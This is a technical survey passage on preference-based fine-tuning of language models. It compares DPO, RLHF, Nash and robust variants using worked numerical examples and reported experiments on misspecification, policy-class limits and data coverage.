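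The average reward can be learned with enough information about annotators. Suppose one annotator of each type labels every pair, and training uses only the pairs on which they all agree. In those pairs, the odds in favour of a response are the product of the types' odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the types' reward differences. Shirali and colleagues multiply the implicit reward difference in the DPO loss by the number of types, so the policy that minimises the loss is the KL-regularised optimum for the average reward.

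The two-group example can be treated as three types, two with strengths 9:3:1 for A, B and C, and one with 1:3:9. All three agree that A beats B in 9/64 of cases and that B beats A in 3/64, so the odds are 3 to 1. A third of log 3 is 0.366, which is the correct difference in average reward between A and B, whereas ordinary DPO fits 0.295. However, the new loss discards every comparison on which the types disagree, which is 81% of A-B comparisons and 91% of A-C comparisons.

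Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right optimum must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but requires more models.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the new loss's on 71.7%. The experiment didn't account for the disadvantage of discarding data, because Shirali and colleagues resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

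Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response, so that disagreement appears as a wide spread. They applied this to a dataset that combines comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness. Penalising responses with a wide spread made the preference model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

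### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))), where k sets how sharply utilities determine choices. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

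If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

when there are many responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies, achieves exactly this bound. For RLHF and DPO with no limit on the distance from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D(k)² and a lower bound that grows roughly in proportion to k.

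| k | Choice probability at the largest utility gap | Best possible guarantee, D(k) | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO, D(k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population that a single reward function fits perfectly. With k = 5, suppose 2.5% of users have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest, and everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the rest. Users then split 50-50 on every pair of responses, so a constant reward has zero excess loss. But the special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, and the labels can't be used to identify it.

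Misspecification can cause much greater distortion when the policy has to stay near a reference. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with k. For example, suppose k = 10 and there are three responses, A, B and C. A minority of 0.02% has utility 1 for B and 0 for A and C, while everyone else has utility 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. A and B both almost always lose to C, but the minority makes B lose very slightly less often. If C appears in the data a million times as often as A or B, the fitted reward depends almost entirely on comparisons with C, and B gets a higher reward than A.

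This wouldn't matter if the policy could write C. But if the reference policy gives C so little probability that the KL limit effectively rules it out, RLHF chooses B over A, even though 73% of users prefer A and A's average utility is 500 times higher. The construction requires the data to come from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same. They also show that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed k.

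### Unknown link functions

Kallus weakens the Bradley-Terry assumption by keeping the single reward function but replacing the logistic curve with an unknown increasing function. This model fits the two-group example if the rewards of A, B and C are evenly spaced and the function equals 0.583 at one step and 0.633 at two. The size of a step is then arbitrary, but Kallus's fixed KL budget determines how far the policy moves.

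However, no increasing function can produce a cycle, because each response in the cycle would still need a higher reward than the next. Leaving the function unknown does not help with the three summaries either. The medium summary wins both of its comparisons, so it must have the highest reward under any increasing function.

Besides policy realizability, the method requires data that cover the pairs the reference policy would generate. It also requires that any two policies that explain the preferences equally well become the same policy once rescaled to the KL budget. Kallus shows that this last condition holds when comparisons link at least three responses per prompt and the reward differences are varied enough. A dataset with only one pair per prompt doesn't meet that requirement.

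### Doubly robust estimators

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, drop the reward function and estimate how often a policy's responses beat those of the reference policy. IPO has the same objective when the pairs come from the reference policy. They start with the win rate that a fitted preference model predicts and add a correction based on the model's errors on real labels, weighted by how much more often the new policy produces each response than the reference does. The estimate converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference policy is correct.

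In the running example with a uniform reference, a policy that always writes A wins 65.6% of the time, counting A against A as half a win. If the preference model predicts 1/2 for every pair, the first part of the estimate is 50%, and with enough data the correction adds the missing 15.6 points. If the preference model is exactly right, the errors average to zero and the weights no longer matter.

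This protects against a wrong preference model, including a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a population with cyclic preferences. But the objective is still an average win rate, so the method weighs one group's preferences against another's as IPO does. The policy class must still contain a good policy.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that offers less protection than the title suggests. The method keeps the usual reward-based model and uses a second, more flexible preference model to reduce the variance of the estimate. The double robustness theorem applies only when the reward-based model is correctly specified. When it isn't, the method converges to the same best fit as ordinary training, and the paper's bound includes a loss of reward that more data doesn't remove. The lower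 variance can still be valuable. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, evaluators preferred the method's responses over those of competing methods 77% to 81% of the time.

### Nash methods

A more general preference model can represent cycles directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that give each ordered pair of responses a score that changes sign when the responses swap places. Scores of log 2 for A over B, B over C and C over A reproduce the three-group cycle exactly. But pairwise scores don't identify a best response, so one also needs a rule for choosing a policy.

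Nash methods treat this choice as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins a comparison when people prefer its response. At the equilibrium, leaving aside the KL penalties, no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the Nash policy. Suppose A beats B with 90% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%. The Borda count ranks A first, because A wins 65% on average. The Nash policy produces A and B one time in six each and C two times in three, because C beats A.

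Gölz and colleagues' guarantee follows from this property. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the possible opponents, and a policy that wins at least half the time against it can't have a much lower average utility. But some loss remains, since without a KL penalty the Nash policy for the three summaries always writes the medium one because it wins a 50.3% majority. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash policy always gives one response exactly when that response beats every other by majority vote.

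Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, approximate the Nash policy in rounds. If π_t is the current policy and P(y ≻ π_t) is the probability that y beats one of its responses, the next policy should be

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η) π_ref(y)^(β/η) π_t(y)^(1 − β/η),

where a larger η means smaller steps. The method, INPO, finds this policy by minimising a squared loss much like IPO's, except that the opponent changes every round. Zhang and colleagues prove that π_{t+1} is the unique policy with zero idealised loss, and that the practical loss on binary labels differs from it only by a constant.

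Realizability is therefore required again, now of the policy class, which must contain the exact update in every round. Zhang and colleagues ensure this by allowing every policy with the same support as the reference. A real network may be unable to represent some of these updates. Because each policy generates the next round's data, an error in one round affects the next. The convergence proof also assumes that the log-ratio between each policy and the reference stays below a fixed bound.

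The experiments depart from the theory in other ways. The bound on the KL divergence from the Nash policy is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, but Zhang and colleagues ran only three. After three rounds the bound is at least 6.4/β² nats, which is too large to be informative for the small values of β in common use. The proof that the practical loss is equivalent to the idealised one also requires pairs drawn at random from the current policy, whereas the experiments paired the best and worst of eight responses.

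Starting from a model based on Llama-3-8B, INPO nevertheless reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.5% for DPO repeated over several rounds. Both used labels from a model that compares two responses directly. With labels from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the win rates were 37.6% for INPO and 28.3% for DPO. The higher scores with direct comparisons are consistent with preferences that no single reward function captures, but the direct model may simply have labelled the responses more accurately.

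## Whether the policy class contains the optimal policy

Even when a single reward function describes the population exactly, a language model may be unable to express it. DPO's derivation requires the policy class to contain the KL-regularised optimum π*. A table with a free entry for every response to every prompt can always represent π*, because it can make one response more likely by making any other less likely.

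Real models have far fewer parameters than possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token responses to a single prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Each parameter therefore affects many responses, and a change that makes one response more likely also shifts the probabilities of others. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) argues that DPO is sound for infinitely expressive models but can fail in real ones, and that these failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

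### DPO as a projection

One can treat a reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for every prompt-response pair. The implicit rewards of a tabular policy fill this space, apart from a constant for each prompt that preferences don't determine. The implicit rewards of a model with d parameters form a surface of at most d dimensions. Gopalan and colleagues describe population DPO as a projection of the true reward r* onto that surface. The distance is the excess loss, which weights each pair of responses by how often annotators compared it.

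If r* lies on the surface, the minimum is zero and the weights don't matter, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the weights determine which pairs are fitted more closely. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't change this trade-off.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how bad the compromise can be, using an example with one prompt and three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. Raising θ favours a₁ over a₂, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of θ makes both a₁ and a₂ more likely than a₃, although both have a higher reward.

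With β = 5, the implicit rewards are 5θ, −5θ and 0, up to a shared constant, and no θ makes them equal 1, 2 and 0.

Suppose annotators compare only a₁ with a₃. The true rewards differ by 1 and the implicit rewards by 5θ, so θ = 0.2 fits perfectly. The policy becomes (0.40, 0.27, 0.33), and its expected reward falls to 0.40 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 0.94. If annotators instead compare only a₁ with a₂, the true difference is −1 and the implicit difference is 10θ, so the fit is θ = −0.1. The expected reward then rises to 1.035.

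| Pairs compared | θ | Probability of a₁, a₂, a₃ | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the start) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| a₁-a₃ only | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.940 | 0.87 |
| a₁-a₂ only | −0.1 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.035 | 1.02 |
| a₂-a₃ only | −0.4 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 1.156 | 0.90 |
| All three equally | −0.085 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.33 | 1.030 | 1.02 |
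| RLHF with the true reward | −0.111 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.039 | 1.02 |

Each policy fitted to a single pair has zero excess loss on that pair's data. After training on a₁-a₃, the policy correctly implies that a₁ beats a₃ in 73% of comparisons. But it also implies that a₁ beats a₂ in 88% of comparisons, when 73% of the population prefers a₂, and a₂, the best response, is now the least likely. When annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the lowest excess loss in the class is 0.14 nats. The fitted policy is then almost the best in the class, even though it wrongly implies that a₃ usually beats a₁.

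The fit to a₂-a₃ has the highest expected reward in the table, but it moves so far from the reference that its KL-regularised objective is lower than the starting policy's.

The failure can also occur when the dataset contains all three kinds of pair. If annotators compare a₁-a₂ and a₂-a₃ equally often, θ is positive whenever they compare a₁-a₃ more than about 3.6 times as often as either of the other pairs. When they compare it ten times as often, θ is 0.08 and the expected reward is 0.97. A table fitted to the same data would recover the true reward differences at any of these ratios.

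RLHF can't reduce the expected reward in this way if its reward model has learned r*. The reference policy is in the class and has no KL penalty, so the best policy in the class must score at least as well on the objective. Because the penalty is never negative, the best policy's expected reward must also be at least as high as the reference policy's. The reward model can't learn r* from comparisons between a₁ and a₃ alone, since they contain no information about a₂. RLHF therefore also needs some comparisons with a₂, but with unlimited labels their share of the dataset makes no difference.

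The example uses the exact minimum of DPO's population loss, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, so poor coverage doesn't explain the failure either.

It is unclear how often language models fail like this. A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and a model with billions of parameters can fit the labels on a few hundred thousand pairs almost perfectly. Its limits probably matter more for responses that weren't compared, whose probabilities also change in training because they depend on the same parameters. Counting dimensions suggests that an arbitrary reward lies off the surface, but it doesn't show how far off, and Gopalan and colleagues don't measure that distance for any language model.

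### Extra variables to absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, based on an observation about RLHF. When β is large, the policy stays close to its starting parameters θ₀, and the RLHF optimum within the class is approximately

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r*(y) g(y)].

Here g(y) is the gradient of log π_ref(y) with respect to the parameters. The average is over responses from the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ. If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse replaces it. The reward enters this formula only through the average of r*(y)g(y), so adding any function δ with E[δ(y)g(y)] = 0 to the reward doesn't change the approximate solution.

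AuxDPO adds such a δ to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss and trains it together with θ. In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so δ may be any function that has the same value for a₁ and a₂. Matching the true rewards requires

5θ + δ₁ = 1, −5θ + δ₁ = 2 and δ₃ = 0,

which gives δ₁ = 1.5 and θ = −0.1. The modified loss reaches its noise floor on all three pairs, so θ no longer depends on how often annotators compared each one.

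Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO's minimum approaches the RLHF optimum as β grows. The methods are best compared by their implicit rewards, which depend on βθ, because a large β keeps θ itself close to its starting value under every method. AuxDPO gives βθ = −0.5 at any β. The RLHF optimum has βθ = −0.56 at β = 5 and −0.51 at β = 50, while DPO trained on a₁-a₃ has βθ = +1 throughout. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum is about −1.0, twice as far from the start as AuxDPO's solution. Many preference-training experiments use β = 0.1 or less, where the approximation is good only if reward differences are very small.

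AuxDPO has a further difficulty in large models. The practical algorithm has one offset for each response in the data, or 2n offsets for n pairs, and a penalty that pushes the average of offset times gradient towards zero. If the model has more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients will usually be linearly independent. That average is then exactly zero only when every offset is zero, which turns AuxDPO into ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues prevent this by slightly rewarding larger offsets and keeping them away from zero. The offsets in a large model may therefore act partly as slack that lets training leave some labels unfitted, which isn't the role the theory gives them.

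The method nevertheless did well when Gopalan and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with up to ten options, which they turned into preference pairs by matching the correct answer with a wrong one. RewardBench 2 is a collection of chosen and rejected responses for testing reward models. They trained each model either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model before this training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher.

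| Model and method | MMLU-Pro, trained on MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro, trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, trained on RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 57.1 | 8.2 | 56.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AuxDPO | 63.3 | 14.3 | 66.7 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 39.6 | 6.3 | 77.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AuxDPO | 45.8 | 12.5 | 86.4 | 43.3 |
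| Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | 53.1 | 11.3 | 55.1 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AuxDPO | 61.8 | 22.2 | 65.3 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO for Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, with a gain of 14.6%. AuxDPO also did better than DPO on the answers that models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO.

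Gopalan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by varying how many parameters training could change. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block of the network, or only small low-rank matrices added to it, as one would expect if the method corrects for a policy class that is too small. But these runs paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so each pair's label was unanimous. The DPO loss has no finite minimum for such labels, so the theorems about population preferences don't apply directly to these runs.

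### When the reward class is too small as well

AuxDPO is designed to reproduce RLHF's solution, which is only as good as the reward model. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when the reward class, the policy class or both may be too small. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and score each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| | Reward class contains r* | Reward class lacks r* |
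|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π* | Both methods reach π* | DPO reaches π*; RLHF does no better and can do worse |
| Policy class lacks π* | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class; DPO does no better and can do worse | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

When the reward is correct but the policy class is limited, RLHF outperforms DPO almost by definition, because its second stage maximises the objective that Shi and colleagues use to score it. They show that the gap can be nonzero, using the same one-parameter policy as before but with true rewards of r, r and 0.

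Half the population prefers a₁ to a₂, so the DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the two have equal implicit rewards, at θ = 0. There, the labels on a₁-a₃ push θ up as much as the labels on a₂-a₃ push it down, so DPO stays at the uniform policy whatever the values of r and β. The RLHF objective has no term for reproducing the tie, so RLHF can lower the probability of a₂ to reduce that of a₃. With r = 12, β = 1 and θ restricted to between −2 and 2, the objective is highest at the two ends of the range. Moving from the uniform policy to either end lowers the probability of a₃ from 33% to 12% and raises the objective from 8.00 to 9.93.

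RLHF moves θ away from zero only if r is more than 3β, because for smaller rewards the KL penalty outweighs the gain. AuxDPO wouldn't help in this example, because its offset absorbs the reward that a₁ and a₂ share and leaves θ at zero. This is consistent with AuxDPO's guarantee, since RLHF also leaves θ at zero when β is large.

Online DPO, in which annotators label pairs sampled from the current policy, may not close the gap, because new pairs change the weights in the projection but not the surface. Shi and colleagues test a sampling scheme called PILAF, which draws pairs from the current policy but gives extra weight to those with lopsided implied preferences. This makes the DPO gradient approximate the gradient of the RLHF objective, provided that the implicit reward differences are already close to the true ones. In a class that is too small, they may never get close. At θ = 2 in the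 example, the labels on a₁-a₂ push θ back towards zero more than six times as hard as the labels on a₁-a₃ push it outwards. Shi and colleagues prove that θ moves towards zero from every other starting point too.

The reverse case uses the same numbers but limits the reward class and gives the policy a full table. Suppose the reward model must score a₃ exactly halfway between a₁ and a₂. The first stage of RLHF must then project onto a limited class, as DPO did in the previous case. The best fit to the labels gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy and its objective stays at 8.00. DPO reaches π*, with an objective of 11.59.

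When the reward and policy classes are both too small but express the same rewards, the first stage of RLHF finds the same reward function as DPO. The DPO policy is already optimal for that function, so the two methods produce equally good policies. Online DPO can do better than both in this case. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and the same limits on θ, ordinary DPO settles at θ = 0.76 with an objective of 15.6. Online DPO that samples from the current policy reaches θ = 2, where the objective is 20.3. The labels on a₂-a₃ pairs keep θ low, because most people prefer a₂ and raising θ puts it below a₃. As the policy generates a₂ less often, those pairs become rare and affect θ less.

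If neither class contains the truth and they express different rewards, RLHF can produce a better policy than DPO even with a badly wrong reward. Shi and colleagues take β = 0.1, true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and a reward class with a single member, which scores the responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This reward ranks a₂, one of the two best responses, last. RLHF still reaches an objective of 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because the wrong reward happens to break the tie that keeps DPO at the uniform policy. A reward model that fits preferences better therefore won't necessarily produce a better policy.

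Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward, so they could calculate the preference probabilities exactly. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF with the true reward beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. It also won when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the more limited of the two.

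With the true reward and a fully trainable policy, RLHF and online DPO should share an optimum, but RLHF gained a clear advantage as the reward scale rose from 0.4 to 4. Online DPO's gradient is a poorer approximation when reward differences are larger, which would explain the advantage. Each experiment used three random seeds. Freezing blocks makes the policy class smaller, but nobody has checked that the fully trainable network contains π*, so the experiments compare more limited classes with less limited ones.

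With finite data, a learned reward model can be more accurate than DPO even when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. For a two-token task in which part of the reward depends on only k of d features, Shi and colleagues prove that n comparisons can reduce the reward model's squared error to the order of (k log d)/n, while DPO's error remains at least of order d/n.

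### Why a reward may be simpler than its optimal policy

Engineers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the output layer, so it isn't obvious that either the reward class or the policy class should be more limited than the other. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which RLHF returns the same policy as maximum likelihood applied directly to the policy, for any dataset, however small. In this case, the reward class consists exactly of the log-probabilities of the policies in the policy class, and a bonus for randomness (entropy) replaces the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

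With a reference policy, their theorem also requires realizability, meaning that the class must contain the policies that maximise the likelihood over all possible policies, both with and without the reference. Shi and colleagues avoid this condition because their matching classes consist of implicit rewards, which already include the reference.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the equality in practice and couldn't. They trained Pythia models to summarise text, starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and using the same preference data and optimiser. In their version of online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward-model scores became a new training pair. Because the labels came from a reward model instead of annotators, this method counts as RLHF in Shi and colleagues' table. Its summaries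 won clearly more often than those from ordinary DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with DPO, although the reward model was trained on no additional human labels.

The new pairs can't contain any information about people that wasn't in the original data. Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gain and found evidence against each as a full account. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps and used the same kind of penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data. Nearly tripling the number of pairs by adding prompts hardly improved the results, so the quantity of redundant data doesn't seem to matter. The improvement over DPO also persisted when all the original pairs came from a single policy, which counts against the idea that reward models help by making better use of varied data.

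Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that checking a summary is easier than writing one. A network may learn a simple reward function from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. Their proof that RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set again assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward.

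Rewards and optimal policies correspond one to one, up to constants, but one can be simpler than the other when a model writes one token at a time. Suppose a response consists of two letters, each *a* or *b*, and the reward is log 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference policy is equally likely to start with either letter. It repeats the first letter 90% of the time if that letter is *a*, but only 10% of the time if it is *b*.

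Although the reward treats the two letters alike, the optimal policy at β = 1 starts with "a" 70% of the time, because a match is more likely after "a" than after "b". The average of exp(reward) over the second letter is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 = 2.8 after "a" and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 = 1.2 after "b", and the policy must choose its first letter in that ratio. A reward model only has to detect a match, but the policy also has to represent what the reference would probably write next.

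Shi and colleagues give the general rule. If q*(t) is the value of writing token t at some point in a response, then

q*(t) = β log E[exp(q*(s)/β)],

where s is the next token, drawn from the reference policy. At the final token, q* equals the reward of the whole response. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each token by exp(q*/β) and rescales. In a long response, the value of the first token therefore depends on every possible continuation. Swamy and colleagues point out that going from a reward to these values means solving a reinforcement learning problem, while going from the values to the policy takes only an exponential and a rescaling. DPO has to learn the values directly, so its implicit reward is as hard to learn as the policy.

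Several of their measurements fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of a set of summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy. Reward models that could give the whole summary any score predicted held-out preferences better than those that had to sum token log-probabilities, even when both used the same underlying network. Including the reference policy, as DPO does, made the predictions worse still.

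Swamy and colleagues also tested tasks where the advantage should vanish. For summaries of only two words, where planning ahead hardly matters, a round of online DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another test they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order. A reward model can't calculate that score without the human summary, and a policy that had the summary could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement there. A second pass of ordinary DPO gave a slight one, so the policy hadn't already reached the highest possible score. The two-word result is weaker evidence, since such short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve.

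If the policy class contains π* and DPO merely needs more comparisons to find it, the gap should close as labels accumulate. If the class lacks π*, some gap can remain even with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. They conclude that determining the policy fully would take far more data than they had. But a policy class without π* could also produce a constant gap, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

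## From the training pairs to the responses the policy writes

Even if the policy class contains π* and labels are unlimited, training can return a bad policy when annotators never compare some of the responses, because the loss does not include pairs outside the data.

### Comparisons that never cross

The comparison graph for a prompt has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that annotators compare. A perfect DPO fit determines the difference in implicit reward along every line, and therefore between any two responses connected by a path. It does not determine the differences between responses in separate parts of the graph.

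Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the running example, so that the strengths of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 8:4:2:1. Annotators compare only A with B and C with D. With a uniform reference and β = 1, a policy that fits these comparisons perfectly must write A twice as often as B, and C twice as often as D, but the combined share of A and B can be anything between 0 and 1. The table shows three perfect fits, with the reward of D set to zero.

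| Share of A and B | Probability of A, B, C, D | Implied probability that A beats C | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the optimum) | 0.53, 0.27, 0.13, 0.07 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 0.33, 0.17, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.07, 0.03, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

All three policies have zero excess loss. The third writes C or D nine times in ten, although 80% of the population prefers A to C, and it scores 1.04, far below the untrained reference. Plain gradient descent on a softmax table would find the second policy. Each label raises the winner's logit by as much as it lowers the loser's, so neither pair's average logit rises relative to the other's.

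Even rare comparisons between B and C would connect the graph, and only the optimum would then fit perfectly. If the graph for a prompt has k separate parts, k − 1 numbers remain free. Many preference datasets have one labelled pair per prompt, so almost every response a model could write is a separate part.

How training affects unlabelled responses depends on the parameters they share with the labelled ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), where the implicit reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The second response's features are halfway between those of the other two, so comparing the first two responses also fixes the reward of the third. The printed weights, 10 and 1, make the third, unseen response the worst. Swapping them gives the case the paper describes,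 in which training on two mediocre responses raises the probability of a better one. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, DPO trained on comparisons among 50 of the responses made the best response more likely, although it wasn't one of the 50.

This works because the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Realizability has no consequences for unlabelled responses when the reward is a table with a separate entry for each response. When responses share features, a correct assumption about the form of the reward can make up for missing comparisons. If that assumption is wrong, the model can fit the training pairs well and still assign the wrong rewards to other responses.

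### From error on the data to error under another policy

Connection alone is enough only when the fit is perfect. Otherwise one also needs to know how often the data include the responses that matter. Let μ be the distribution that generated the training responses. The concentrability coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. If a policy writes some response 20% of the time and the data include it 1% of the time, C(π) is at least 20. The average of any non-negative quantity over responses from π is at most C(π) times its average over the data. The coefficient in the iREPO theorem serves the same purpose but compares squared errors directly.

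Song and colleagues use this to turn an error in reward into a loss of performance. Let π̂ be the trained policy, r̂ its implicit reward, and d = r* − r̂ the error. Write J for the KL-regularised objective under the true reward. If one scores π* and π̂ with r̂ instead, π̂ must do at least as well, because it is the optimum for its own implicit reward. Going back to r* changes each policy's score by its average error, and the KL penalties stay the same. Therefore

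J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[d(y) − d(y′)], with y drawn from π* and y′ from π̂.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the square root of the average of (d(y) − d(y′))². Changing the distribution of both responses to μ then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π*) C(π̂) ε),

where ε is the mean squared error in reward differences over pairs drawn independently from μ. If ε = 0.0001 and both coefficients are 10, the loss of performance is at most 0.1. If both are 1,000, the bound is 10.

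C(π*) describes how well the data cover the policy one wants to compete with. C(π̂) depends on the policy that training produces, which nobody knows in advance. Without some control over that policy, a guarantee that involves C(π̂) has to assume that the data cover every policy in the class (all-policy coverage). A guarantee that involves only C(π*) needs the data to cover just π* (single-policy coverage).

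### DPO and RLHF with partial coverage

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs all-policy coverage, whereas RLHF needs less because it samples from the policy during training. Their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, and the reference can write only A and B. They take the optimal policy, multiply the probabilities of A and B by exp(−√ε/β), and give the remainder to C. The implicit rewards of A and B are then each too low by √ε. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the policy writes C 63% of the time. The reference never writes C, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is −∞.

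The construction has a small error in the implicit reward because Song and colleagues measure the reward's absolute level. But the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, which is exactly right. The excess loss is therefore zero however often the policy writes C, which is a separate part of the comparison graph. Song and colleagues also show that an exact minimiser of the population IPO loss can fail in the same way.

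RLHF avoids this outcome because it calculates the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy it is training, so any policy that wrote C would incur an infinite penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues therefore assume only that the data cover the policies within that bound. They acknowledge that RLHF could fail too if the reward model could give C an infinite score.

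Both these coverage assumptions are extremely demanding for language models. If a prompt has 10^470 possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−470 or less, so covering every policy requires a coefficient of at least 10^470. Covering only nearby policies hardly helps, because with R′ = β = 1, a policy within the allowed distance can still write that response about 0.2% of the time, which gives a ratio above 10^467.

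A KL-regularised optimum can change the probability of any response, relative to its reference, by a factor of at most exp(2R′/β), which gives a much better bound. When R′ = 1, this factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 × 10^8 at β = 0.1. The same limit would apply to DPO if one restricted its implicit reward differences to at most 2R′. Much of the advantage that Song and colleagues attribute to online sampling therefore comes from bounding the reward.

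Song and colleagues' own method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses to the DPO loss and needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence from the reference of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. On general chat with Llama-3-8B, its length-adjusted win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO, but training took 18 hours instead of 3. They note that HyPO still did worse than full RLHF at summarisation, so controlling the divergence accounts for only part of the gap between DPO and RLHF.

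### Low reward error and high regret

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best one. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the reference policy produces one response with probability 1/n⁴. The learned reward is too high by n for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error is 1/n², which shrinks as n grows.

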